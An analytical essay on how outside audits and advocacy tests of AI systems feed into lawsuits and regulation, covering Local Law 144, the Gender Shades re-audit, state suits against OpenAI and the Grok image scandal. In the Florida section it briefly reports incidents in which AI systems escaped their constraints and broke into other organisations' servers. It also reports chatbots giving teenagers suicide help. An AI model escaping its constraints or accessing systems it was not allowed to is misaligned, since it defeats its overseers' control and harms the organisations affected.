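A law can require audits so that they don't depend on a government's goodwill. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

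For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether the law covers the tools they do use. Xiao and colleagues note that, according to critics, an employer can avoid the law's effect by adding a human reviewer. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer has nothing to audit or is hiding a tool.

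The published audits also likely show better results than average, because an employer with a bad result has more reason to decide the law doesn't apply. The law doesn't require an employer that publishes a bad result to fix the tool, though the employer may face a discrimination claim under other laws.

In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. A legal duty to audit isn't enough if the audited company decides whether the duty applies and the regulator rarely checks.

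### The 2019 re-audit of face analysis

There is some evidence that companies respond when outsiders name them, even when they have no legal duty to. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. The software guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female, and it made most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women.

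For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through newer versions of the three products. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate in the re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
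| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved a great deal and did better in the re-audit than Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those of the named companies before the first audit, as one would expect if publicity had prompted the improvements.

The re-audit can't prove that the first audit caused the improvements. The first audit didn't test Amazon and Kairos, so they may have been improving too. The three named companies may already have been working on new versions. They also knew what kind of photographs the auditors would use, so they could have improved more on those than on others. Still, large improvements at all three companies in little over a year are hard to attribute to coincidence.

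The first audit, *Gender Shades*, also seems to have influenced official testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had regularly tested facial recognition for years, with far more resources than the audit's two researchers, who used a set of politicians' photographs. But Raji and colleagues write that NIST did not measure differences between demographic groups before *Gender Shades*. When it did so in 2019, it found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

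### Should official auditors replace advocacy tests?

The case for leaving this work to official or accredited auditors rests on access and consistency. They could examine usage logs and internal tests to establish how common a harm is and what the company knew. They could also apply the same standard to every company, so that no one could pick the product, prompts and pass mark to suit a campaign.

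Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system of this kind for the most advanced AI developers. Accredited experts would have deep access to confidential information, and a public-interest body would supervise them. The audits would cover facilitation of self-harm as well as cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments today rely on public information and publicly available products, which seldom show whether a result would hold more generally. Most persona tests have this limitation.

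The proposal by Brundage and colleagues would still allow advocacy tests. They call the existing outside assessments valuable but insufficient, and they want legal protection for good-faith safety research. The deepest audits they describe aren't yet feasible, so replacing advocacy tests now would mean relying on audits much shallower than the proposal's ideal.

Company-paid audits can also be less reliable. In a two-year randomised trial that Raji and colleagues cite, environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them than when the audited firms did. Other studies found that car owners picked lenient inspectors when they had a choice, and that inspectors were more lenient at factories they had inspected before.

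An AI audit has already shown some of these weaknesses. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue controlled the audit's scope, which was limited to documents about one of its assessments, and required people to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the results. According to Birhane and colleagues, HireVue announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after the advocacy group EPIC complained to the FTC. EPIC seems to have achieved more than ORCAA, although it had less access.

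This is a good argument against letting companies choose and pay their auditors, but not against accreditation. A regulator could assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry, much as in the environmental trial. Unlike with a persona test, the company would still know about the audit and could prepare for it, as hospitals seem to do for inspections. In a study of 205 English hospitals, patients rated the wards cleaner during inspection periods.

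Supporters of outside groups also say that regulators are too slow, which fits the FTC's chatbot orders but not eSafety's notices in Australia. eSafety published its findings within five months, and Chub AI left Australia before then. An investigator's speed seems to depend more on its powers and priorities than on whether it is part of government.

Much of the evidence for outside oversight also comes from people who practise it. Raji co-wrote the 2019 re-audit, *Outsider Oversight* and the survey by Birhane and colleagues, so the three papers don't independently confirm one another. The environmental trial and the hospital study are more persuasive because other researchers carried them out in fields where Raji had no stake.

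Even if society needs outsiders, they don't have to be advocacy groups. Clark and Reuters produced useful evidence without running a campaign. Advocacy groups mainly add persistence. Reporters usually move on to another story, and academics get little credit for repeating a test, while CCDH has tested ChatGPT several times since 2025. The incident counts suggest that advocacy groups are also more willing to sue.

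Replacing advocacy tests would therefore be a mistake, at least until official auditors have better access and more independence. But a legislator who wants to know how many children receive harmful replies should press companies for their logs, because more persona tests would not answer that question.

### Joint projects

Many investigations fit more than one category. CCDH produced *Killer Apps* with CNN, and Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative tested Instacart's prices with a journalism non-profit. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society, a research institute, worked together on *Null Compliance*. Researchers can also classify the same audit differently. Birhane and colleagues treat *Gender Shades* as academic work, while Raji and colleagues credit it to the Algorithmic Justice League, the advocacy group that Buolamwini founded.

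Universities, campaign groups and newsrooms can fill gaps in each other's work by collaborating. A university can supply statistical skills that a small campaign group lacks, and the group can find people who have been hurt but would never answer a researcher's advertisement. A newsroom brings lawyers, editors and a large audience. Politicians who use such evidence often combine different sources themselves. A letter to Meta from Senator Edward J. Markey's office cited Reuters' findings about the company's rules together with a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers said they had used AI companions. The survey gave an idea of how many children might be affected, which Meta's rules could not show.

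A partnership can also make evidence look stronger than it is. The partners usually share the same data and interest in a striking result, so a mistake in the coding affects all of them. For example, CNN helped to run the test reported in *Killer Apps*, so its coverage doesn't independently confirm CCDH's findings.

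## How reports are used in lawsuits

Civil society groups can't fine a company or order it to change a product, so they often hope that someone with legal powers will use their findings. In the United States that is usually a state attorney general, who can bring a consumer protection suit alleging unfair or deceptive business practices. Between June and November 2026, ten states brought such suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT. Florida's complaint cites CCDH and Common Sense Media, and Oregon's cites Common Sense Media.

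### What a report must prove at each stage

The standard of proof rises as a case goes on, so a report that helps lawyers in the first month may be of little use at trial.

| Stage | What the report must show | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | A reason to question the company | Nobody needs to |
| Complaint | Facts that support a particular allegation | The state's lawyers, after a reasonable check |
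| Motion to dismiss | Facts that would break the law if true | Nobody yet |
| Discovery | Which company records to demand | The group, if either side questions it |
| Trial | That the product behaved as alleged | Testers for transcripts, an expert for rates |
| Settlement | That a jury might believe the evidence | The likely witnesses |

An attorney general can open an investigation on as little as one saved transcript of a serious harm, and most can demand documents from a company before suing it. In June 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that they wanted internal documents, including some on the safety of minors.

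Dates can help show whether a report prompted officials to act. On 23 January 2026, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding stronger action against sexual images made with Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. CCDH and The New York Times had published their estimates of the number of images the day before. Thirty-five offices are unlikely to have agreed on a letter overnight, so those estimates probably didn't prompt it, though earlier reports may have.

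After a state files its complaint, the company usually moves to dismiss the case, arguing that what the state alleges it did would not break the law even if true. The judge generally assumes at this stage that the alleged facts are true, so a badly chosen sample in the report rarely matters. The judge doesn't assume that sweeping conclusions are true, so it helps a state more to allege that ChatGPT wrote a suicide note on an account registered to a 13-year-old than to allege that ChatGPT is dangerous. A state that survives the motion hasn't proved that the report it relies on is right, because the judge hasn't yet examined the evidence.

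In discovery, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. A good report helps lawyers decide what to ask for. For example, lawyers could settle the dispute over ChatGPT's parental alerts by asking OpenAI for the rule that triggers an alert, the time when each parent linked an account and the number of alerts sent. OpenAI can also make demands of the investigating group, which may have to hand over raw transcripts, discarded runs and emails in which staff discussed what they hoped to find.

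At trial the rule against hearsay becomes important. Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the courtroom and that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies. With CCDH's *Fake Friend*, the effect of the rule would depend on what a state wanted to prove:

- To prove that ChatGPT wrote suicide notes, the state would use the recording, and the tester who made it would confirm that it is genuine. ChatGPT's replies are generally not hearsay, because a program isn't a person and the state isn't claiming that the notes are true.
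- To prove that 53% of the responses were harmful, the state would need testimony from people who designed the test or coded the responses. A judge would probably treat the figure as expert evidence.
- To prove that OpenAI had a warning, the state could use the report without showing that its findings were correct. It would need to show that OpenAI knew of the report, and OpenAI's public reply in August 2025 does that.

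A regulator's report is easier to use as evidence than a private group's, because the hearsay rule has an exception for public agencies' findings and no equivalent for private groups. In federal civil cases, this exception lets judges admit an agency's findings from an authorised investigation unless something suggests they are untrustworthy.

Federal judges admit expert evidence only if the party offering it shows that it probably rests on enough facts and on a reliable method, properly applied. Florida's courts use a similar test. Judges ask whether others can repeat the method, what its error rate is and whether specialists have reviewed it. CCDH's published prompts and repeated runs would help its report meet this test, but OpenAI's lawyers would point out that it lacks ages and a figure for agreement between coders.

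An expert may rely on a report that the jury never sees, if other experts in the field would reasonably do the same. But a state that expects a trial would do better to have its own expert write a new protocol and rerun the test before the company withdraws the model.

Most civil cases end without a trial. A shocking transcript in a report can push a company to settle, because its lawyers can't predict how a jury would react. Companies also settle to avoid legal costs and disclosing internal documents, so the transcript's effect is hard to isolate. A settlement, such as Harbor Group's over its leasing chatbot, doesn't confirm the report's findings.

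### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies largely on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Under that law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. Each wilful violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

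Florida's complaint first quotes OpenAI's public statements. For instance, OpenAI's LinkedIn advertising promised parents "always-on teen safety protections", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Paragraphs 69 to 86 then offer evidence that ChatGPT is dangerous for teenagers. They cite surveys by Common Sense Media and Florida Atlantic University, and studies from Drexel University and the MIT Media Lab. They also cite tests by CCDH, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark and the Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan.

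| Evidence | What Florida uses it for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media survey | 72% of teenagers have used AI for companionship | Covers AI companions, not ChatGPT in particular |
| Drexel study | Teenagers show signs of addiction to chatbots | Based on Reddit posts about companion chatbots |
| MIT experiment | People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier | Lonely people may simply use it more |
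| Clark's test | Chatbots supported harmful ideas, one of them 90% of the time | Combines the results of ten chatbots |
| CCDH's test | ChatGPT gave fake teenagers dangerous plans and suicide notes | Cited through a news report |
| Vasan's test | A chatbot encouraged a girl who heard voices to go into the woods | Tested companion apps, not ChatGPT |
| Florida Atlantic survey | 13% of teenage chatbot users had seen suicidal messages | Covers chatbots in general |

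Only the MIT and CCDH evidence is about ChatGPT alone. The other evidence can show that chatbots pose risks to teenagers, and perhaps that OpenAI should have looked for those risks in its own product, but not that OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT were false.

Florida also changed some of the findings it cited. Common Sense Media's headline finding was that nearly three in four teenagers had used AI companions. Florida described this as using AI "for companionship", although a teenager may try a companion app out of curiosity. In its account of Clark's study, Florida wrote "90% of the time", but the figure refers to nine of ten chatbots, each asked once. Florida left out the one idea that no chatbot supported, as well as ChatGPT's own results, which Clark had published.

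Florida's lawyers described CCDH's test in paragraphs 78 and 79 almost entirely through a news report on the website of PBS, the American public broadcaster. They attributed the phrase "trio of emotionally devastating suicide notes" to one of the researchers, but it was the reporter's. If they had cited CCDH's recordings, with the date and the age on the account, a witness could later have confirmed the allegation. Florida was sensible to leave out the 53% figure, because it needs far more explanation than the notes do.

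Paragraph 83 is much weaker. In it, Florida alleges that every "investigation into adolescent use of ChatGPT leads to the same result", which is that ChatGPT is designed to act like a friend and then "betrays any vulnerable adolescents". The footnote cites only one investigation, *Fake Friend*.

*Fake Friend* reports one test and doesn't review the other investigations, so it can't establish what every investigation found. It doesn't support the word "any" either, because a quarter of CCDH's prompts in the app drew no harmful reply. The claim about design is stronger still, and Florida would need internal documents to prove it.

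Exaggeration is common in complaints, and this sentence is unlikely to cause the case to fail. A judge can ignore it and consider the specific allegations around it. But OpenAI needs only one favourable investigation to prove the sentence false, and could then ask what else the state failed to check. The mistake could also damage CCDH's credibility, even though CCDH never made the claim.

In paragraph 8, Florida says it makes its allegations about the defendants' public statements on "personal knowledge" and all its other allegations, including those based on this research, on "information and belief." Lawyers use the second phrase for things they believe but haven't confirmed first-hand. To present this research to a jury as evidence, Florida would have to call the researchers or repeat the tests.

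Working out the penalty would also require OpenAI's records, because a persona test can't establish the number of teenagers involved. If a court counted one violation for each of 10,000 Florida teenagers, for example, the maximum penalty would be $100 million.

The case changed courts twice over the summer, before any court had ruled on the CCDH evidence. OpenAI moved it to federal court, where Judge Aileen Cannon took it over, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported that in September a federal judge returned the case to state court because the federal court lacked jurisdiction. The ruling favored Florida but decided only which court should hear the case.

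Later that month Florida sought an urgent order to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reported that the state cited harm to minors and incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and broken into other organisations' servers. Those incidents are better evidence of urgency than a chatbot test from the previous summer. However, they support the limits on development much better than the ban for minors, because they provide little evidence about whether a 13-year-old can safely use ChatGPT.

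### Eight more states, then Oregon

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated, share outside lawyers and used large identical passages. A finding repeated in all eight complaints therefore has no more support than it would if it appeared in only one.

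The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints rely heavily on evidence from inside the company, including whistleblowers' statements and OpenAI's admissions about AI agents that misbehaved. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents.

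*States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by AsiaOne, reports that all the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The states replied that it was far from clear that the new version was less dangerous. The timing matters more if a state wants an order to change ChatGPT, because it then needs evidence that the problem continues. For a penalty over a false statement made in 2025, it needs evidence about the product as it was that year.

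OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It added that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. Laura Zimmerman, who leads research on young people and AI at Common Sense Media, questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers. Even if the figures are right, they don't disprove the charge, because a small number of teenagers could still spend hours a day confiding in ChatGPT, and a safety claim can be false even if most people use the product only briefly.

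Oregon sued on 17 November, seeking at least $2.035 billion in damages, as well as penalties and stronger safeguards. Its complaint relies on newer evidence, the Youth AI Safety Institute's October assessment of ChatGPT for Teens. *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work* (Megaw, 2026) reports that the state cites the institute's tests of age detection and crisis referrals. Oregon alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that the teen version had closed earlier safety gaps.

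This is a better use of a report than the one in Florida's paragraph 83, because the institute tested the same product and the same promises that Oregon is suing over. The finding on age detection is especially useful because it bears on a specific promise OpenAI made. The missing crisis referrals are less clearly a matter of deception, because Oregon would have to show that OpenAI had promised something better.

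Oregon's account of the alerts can be challenged. The state's lawyers wrote that the teen version did not alert parents when a young user asked about risky topics such as suicide, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). But the institute itself received two alerts after the launch, so Oregon could prove that alerts were unreliable but not that they never came. The three-hour delay may also explain some of the failures.

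The tests can't support the $2 billion claim either. No Oregonian took part in them, and the state would need its own records to show what it spent because of ChatGPT. Attorney General Dan Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit, which arose from incidents across the country. A state can sometimes get an order against deceptive advertising without a local victim, but it needs evidence of loss to win damages.

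In its announcement, Oregon's Department of Justice wrote that "multiple studies" had shown ChatGPT giving children instructions for suicide and writing suicide notes (Duncan (2026), *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). The description resembles *Fake Friend*, but the announcement names none of the studies, so it doesn't establish whether Oregon relied on that report. CCDH has said that its research is helping with legal action. Florida's citations confirm this for one case. They show that lawyers found the research useful, but not that it persuaded a judge or changed what OpenAI did.

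Virginia and Oregon have also sued over Grok. The public counts of Grok's images would help a state show the scale of the problem, but not how many of its residents were affected. A state that seeks a penalty for each victim would therefore need xAI's logs.

### Deceptive advertising and deaths

Persona tests suit claims of deception because both concern the product in general. If a company tells parents that its chatbot protects 13-year-olds, and the protection fails when a tester opens an account as a 13-year-old, the result can support a deception claim even if the tester wasn't harmed. The test has to cover the same product, kind of account and period as the promise. The promise also has to be specific enough to be false. A court may treat OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" as ordinary advertising talk because it is so vague, but a tester can check a promise of always-on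 protections.

A family that sues over a death must show what the chatbot told the person who died, that the company was at fault, and that the person would probably not have died otherwise. A test on a fake account can't show any of this, because the chatbot may have answered the real user differently.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, based their suit against OpenAI on his conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that ChatGPT was helping him plan a "beautiful suicide" by that month, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, they also allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and tracked his decline but never stopped it.

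If that number is right, it is far better evidence of what OpenAI could have known than any advocacy report. CCDH published *Fake Friend* in August, four months after Adam died, which was too late to warn OpenAI. The report could support the argument that OpenAI had a warning before a later death in similar circumstances.

OpenAI also uses the same conversations in its defence. It answered the suit by saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken the terms of use, and that he had been at risk of suicide before he used ChatGPT. A jury will have to weigh the referrals against the replies that helped him toward suicide. Short extracts chosen by either side could badly mislead the jury, so the full logs matter. Florida's own complaint also recounts Adam's story, but it cites his parents' allegations, which are not themselves evidence.

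Megan Garcia brought a similar suit against Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died in February 2024 after months of conversations with its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

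The ruling matters because companies still dispute that a chatbot is a product. In three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose gunman had used ChatGPT, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. OpenAI also said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). These are serious defences to a claim that ChatGPT caused the deaths, but they are much weaker against a claim of deception, which concerns OpenAI's own statements about its product.

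Tests can still serve as supporting evidence in a wrongful-death lawsuit. A family that claims a product's design was defective often has to show that a safer design was feasible. Claude's results in CCDH's *Killer Apps* could help show this for late 2025, but not for earlier years, when models and safeguards were different.

Some advocacy groups represent families instead of testing products. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy organisation, filed four suits against OpenAI on the same day as the eight states, having already filed a dozen with other lawyers. One of the earlier cases concerns Amaurie Lacey, who died by suicide at 17. It is now part of a joint proceeding in California, according to Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. In such cases the group mainly contributes legal work, and the evidence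 comes from the family and the company.

### When testers and groups can sue

An attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, but a private plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a real injury of its own that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Testers have difficulty showing an injury because they approach a company expecting bad treatment and usually lose nothing.

The Supreme Court allowed an exception in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). A Black tester who asked about apartments was told that none were available, while a white tester was told that some were. Neither intended to rent. The Court held that the Black tester could sue because the Fair Housing Act gives any person a right to truthful information about available housing, and she had been lied to. The white tester could not sue on that ground because he had been told the truth.

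Few chatbot testers could rely on *Havens*. If a landlord's chatbot lied to a Black tester about whether a flat was free, she would be in almost the same position as the Black tester in that 1982 case. But someone who poses as a 13-year-old to see whether ChatGPT gives dangerous advice would need a law that gives testers a right to something ChatGPT denied them. In 2023 the Supreme Court took up the case of a disability tester who checked hotel websites without planning to stay, but dismissed it without settling how far testers' right to sue extends.

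*Havens* also let a fair housing group sue in its own name. The landlord's lies had impaired the group's work counselling people and referring them to housing, and the group had spent money to counter the lies. Many organisations later argued that spending money in response to a practice was enough to let them sue over it.

The Court rejected that argument in 2024, in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, a case brought by opponents of an abortion drug. It held that a group can't create its own injury by spending money to study and oppose something. It called *Havens* an unusual case and distinguished it because the landlord there had directly interfered with the group's core services.

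Spending money or staff time on testing an AI system isn't enough to let a group sue in federal court, so CCDH couldn't sue OpenAI just because *Fake Friend* took months of staff time. A group that counsels tenants would have a better case if a chatbot's false answers disrupted its counseling. The simplest solution is to sue alongside someone who was harmed, as Open Communities did with Elizabeth Richardson in the Harbor Group case.

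State and local courts can have more generous rules. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, sued Meta in the District of Columbia's Superior Court under the District's human rights and consumer protection laws. It alleged that Meta's system for choosing who sees an ad steered for-profit college ads towards Black users and public university ads towards white users.

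The consumer protection law lets non-profits sue on behalf of consumers. In 2021 the District's highest court held that a public interest organisation with a sufficient connection to those consumers can sue without the kind of injury that federal courts require, so the choice of court was as important as the evidence.

The evidence came largely from academics. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California had bought pairs of ads, one for a for-profit college and one for a comparable public university, and aimed both at the same audience. Meta showed the for-profit ads to a larger share of Black users. The researchers' targeting couldn't have caused this difference, since it was the same for both ads. Users' clicks may have contributed, because Meta's system learns from them, but that would not make the difference lawful.

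A judge let the Equal Rights Center's case against Meta go forward in 2025. In discovery, the center could seek records of how Meta's system had distributed real colleges' ads in the District of Columbia. The researchers could not see those records.

### Complaints in Europe

European groups can also complain to a regulator, which often takes less evidence at the start than a lawsuit. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, anyone can file a complaint about the handling of their personal data or authorise a non-profit to do it for them. The regulator then investigates with its own powers. The group avoids most of the cost of a lawsuit, but it gives up control over the pace and may wait years for a decision.

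In March 2025 the Austrian group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU. A Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, had asked ChatGPT about himself. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, and included correct details about his home town and children. Noyb argued that the reply broke the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

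The complaint was about one man's data, so one saved reply was enough to show the error, without a failure rate or a panel of coders. By the time noyb filed, OpenAI had let ChatGPT search the web, and it no longer repeated the story about Holmen. His saved copy was the main evidence that it ever had. Noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, which a regulator could check but Holmen and noyb could not.

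Approved groups in the EU can also sue on behalf of many consumers at once. Since June 2023, a directive on representative actions has required member states to let them seek injunctions and compensation for breaches of listed consumer laws, including the GDPR and now the AI Act. These groups don't have to show an injury of their own, so standing is much less of an obstacle than in the United States.

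Claimants still have to prove that a company broke the law. In May 2025 a German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta training AI on its users' public posts. Nobody disputed that Meta planned to do this, because Meta had announced it. The court refused the order, finding after a preliminary review that the training was lawful.

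## How reports shape legislation and regulatory action

Legislators and regulators can act on weaker evidence than a court needs. A legislator can vote for a new rule without proving that a company harmed a particular child, and a regulator can open an investigation because of news reports. Civil society groups therefore have more chances to influence laws than verdicts, but their influence on laws is harder to establish. A new rule usually has several causes, and the groups have a reason to claim credit for it because donors want to see results.

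### Telling influence from coincidence

The first step in judging whether a report influenced an official decision is to compare their dates. A report can't have caused a decision made before it came out, but readers can miss the order of events when a news story mentions the two in consecutive paragraphs. Even a decision made a week after a report may have been in preparation for months.

The next evidence to look for is citations in regulators' decisions, hearing records and bill analyses (the summaries that legislative staff write to explain a bill). As with Florida's complaint, a citation doesn't show that a report changed anyone's mind, because staff may look for evidence after a bill's sponsor has decided what to do. A citation is stronger evidence of influence if officials use the report's finding to justify a particular clause than if a witness only submitted the report.

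Comparing the group's recommendations with the text that passed also helps, but only unusual matches are informative. A law that protects children is very little evidence of influence by a group that asked for better protection of children. But if a statute contains the same peculiar list of forbidden outputs that the group drafted, someone probably copied it.

Finally, lawmakers may have been responding to something else, such as a death, a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation, and might have passed much the same law without the report.

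Officials' correspondence can sometimes show how a report shaped legislation or regulatory action. For example, on 7 January 2026 someone requested records of Ofcom's "urgent contact" with X about Grok under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* (2026).

### The first weeks of the Grok scandal

The official response to Grok's sexualised images is a good case for checking dates because so much happened within a month. Most of the dates below come from AI Forensics' policy brief.

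| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 December 2025 | A post on Grok's account apologises for sexualised images of two young girls |
| 2 January 2026 | French authorities open an inquiry after two members of parliament raise the issue |
| 5 January | AI Forensics publishes its count, and Ofcom contacts X |
| 8 January | The European Commission extends an order requiring X to keep its documents about Grok |
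| 9 January | X limits image generation to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 15 January | X says it has stopped Grok's account from making intimate images of real people |
| 22 January | CCDH and The New York Times publish their estimates |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

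CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualised images came out 20 days after the French inquiry began and 10 days after Ofcom opened its investigation, so it can't have triggered the first responses. Conger and colleagues noted in the Times that Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had already started investigating. Officials already knew that Grok was undressing people in photographs, but until the two estimates published that day, they had no public estimate of whether it had done so thousands or millions of times.

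AI Forensics is more likely to have influenced events, though not the French inquiry, which began three days before its report was published. Ofcom contacted X on the day the report came out and gave the company until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*. There was therefore very little time for the report to have prompted Ofcom's contact.

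The Commission's order, X's restrictions and Ofcom's formal investigation came later, so AI Forensics could have contributed to them. AI Forensics also sent examples to French regulators. But the images were public, the women in them were complaining, and French authorities were already investigating. The other authorities would probably have acted within days anyway.

CCDH's estimate may have been a final factor in the Commission's decision to open a formal investigation, but there is no good evidence of this. The investigation is the easiest step to misread because it came four days after the estimate. A news story carried by LexisNexis (2026) described the estimate directly after the Commission's announcement. However, the Commission had been preserving evidence since at least 8 January, and it named no outside research in the short version of its press release.

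### The British and European cases

Neither case had ended by early December 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that the regulator acted on "widespread reports" about Grok, but doesn't name any. Ofcom then gathered its own evidence. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, Ofcom announced in February that it would run a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok, using accounts and devices that it controlled. This method resembles a civil society group's account tests.

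The investigation has led to one change so far. Ofcom found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes see pornography on X, and X fixed the problem. Ofcom says this had no direct connection with the reports about Grok, so the change can't be attributed to the outside counts.

In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom planned to publish another update before the end of the year.

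Ofcom also decided in February that xAI was outside its powers in this investigation, which limits what it can do with some of the best outside evidence. AI Forensics found the most explicit material on Grok's own website and app, not on X. It pointed out in January that the EU's Digital Services Act didn't cover the website or app either.

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announces an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. AI Forensics had recommended almost exactly this. But the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce such risks, so nearly any case about Grok under it would involve the same question. AI Forensics also made a more unusual proposal, that AI developers should share responsibility for the risks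 when they embed their models in large platforms. Adopting that proposal would have been a better sign of influence, but the Commission's announcement doesn't mention it.

The counts could still matter when the Commission judges X's risk assessments. Vergnolle, who studied three years of these assessments, found that none assessed Grok and that one called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000, which makes that rating look badly wrong for January 2026. This doesn't prove that the rating was unreasonable when X wrote it, but X would find it hard to justify leaving the counts out of its next assessment.

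The Commission has already criticised another company, Meta, for not adequately considering external evidence of how many young children use Facebook and Instagram. This was one reason its preliminary findings called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". Writing for CCDH, Sarah K (2026) concludes in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* that platforms must now engage with independent research. CCDH has an interest in that conclusion, but the Commission's criticism of Meta supports it.

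The EU also passed a new law banning "nudifier" systems. The Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act before the Grok surge, and in March 2026 members of the European Parliament called for adding the ban, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal in May, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

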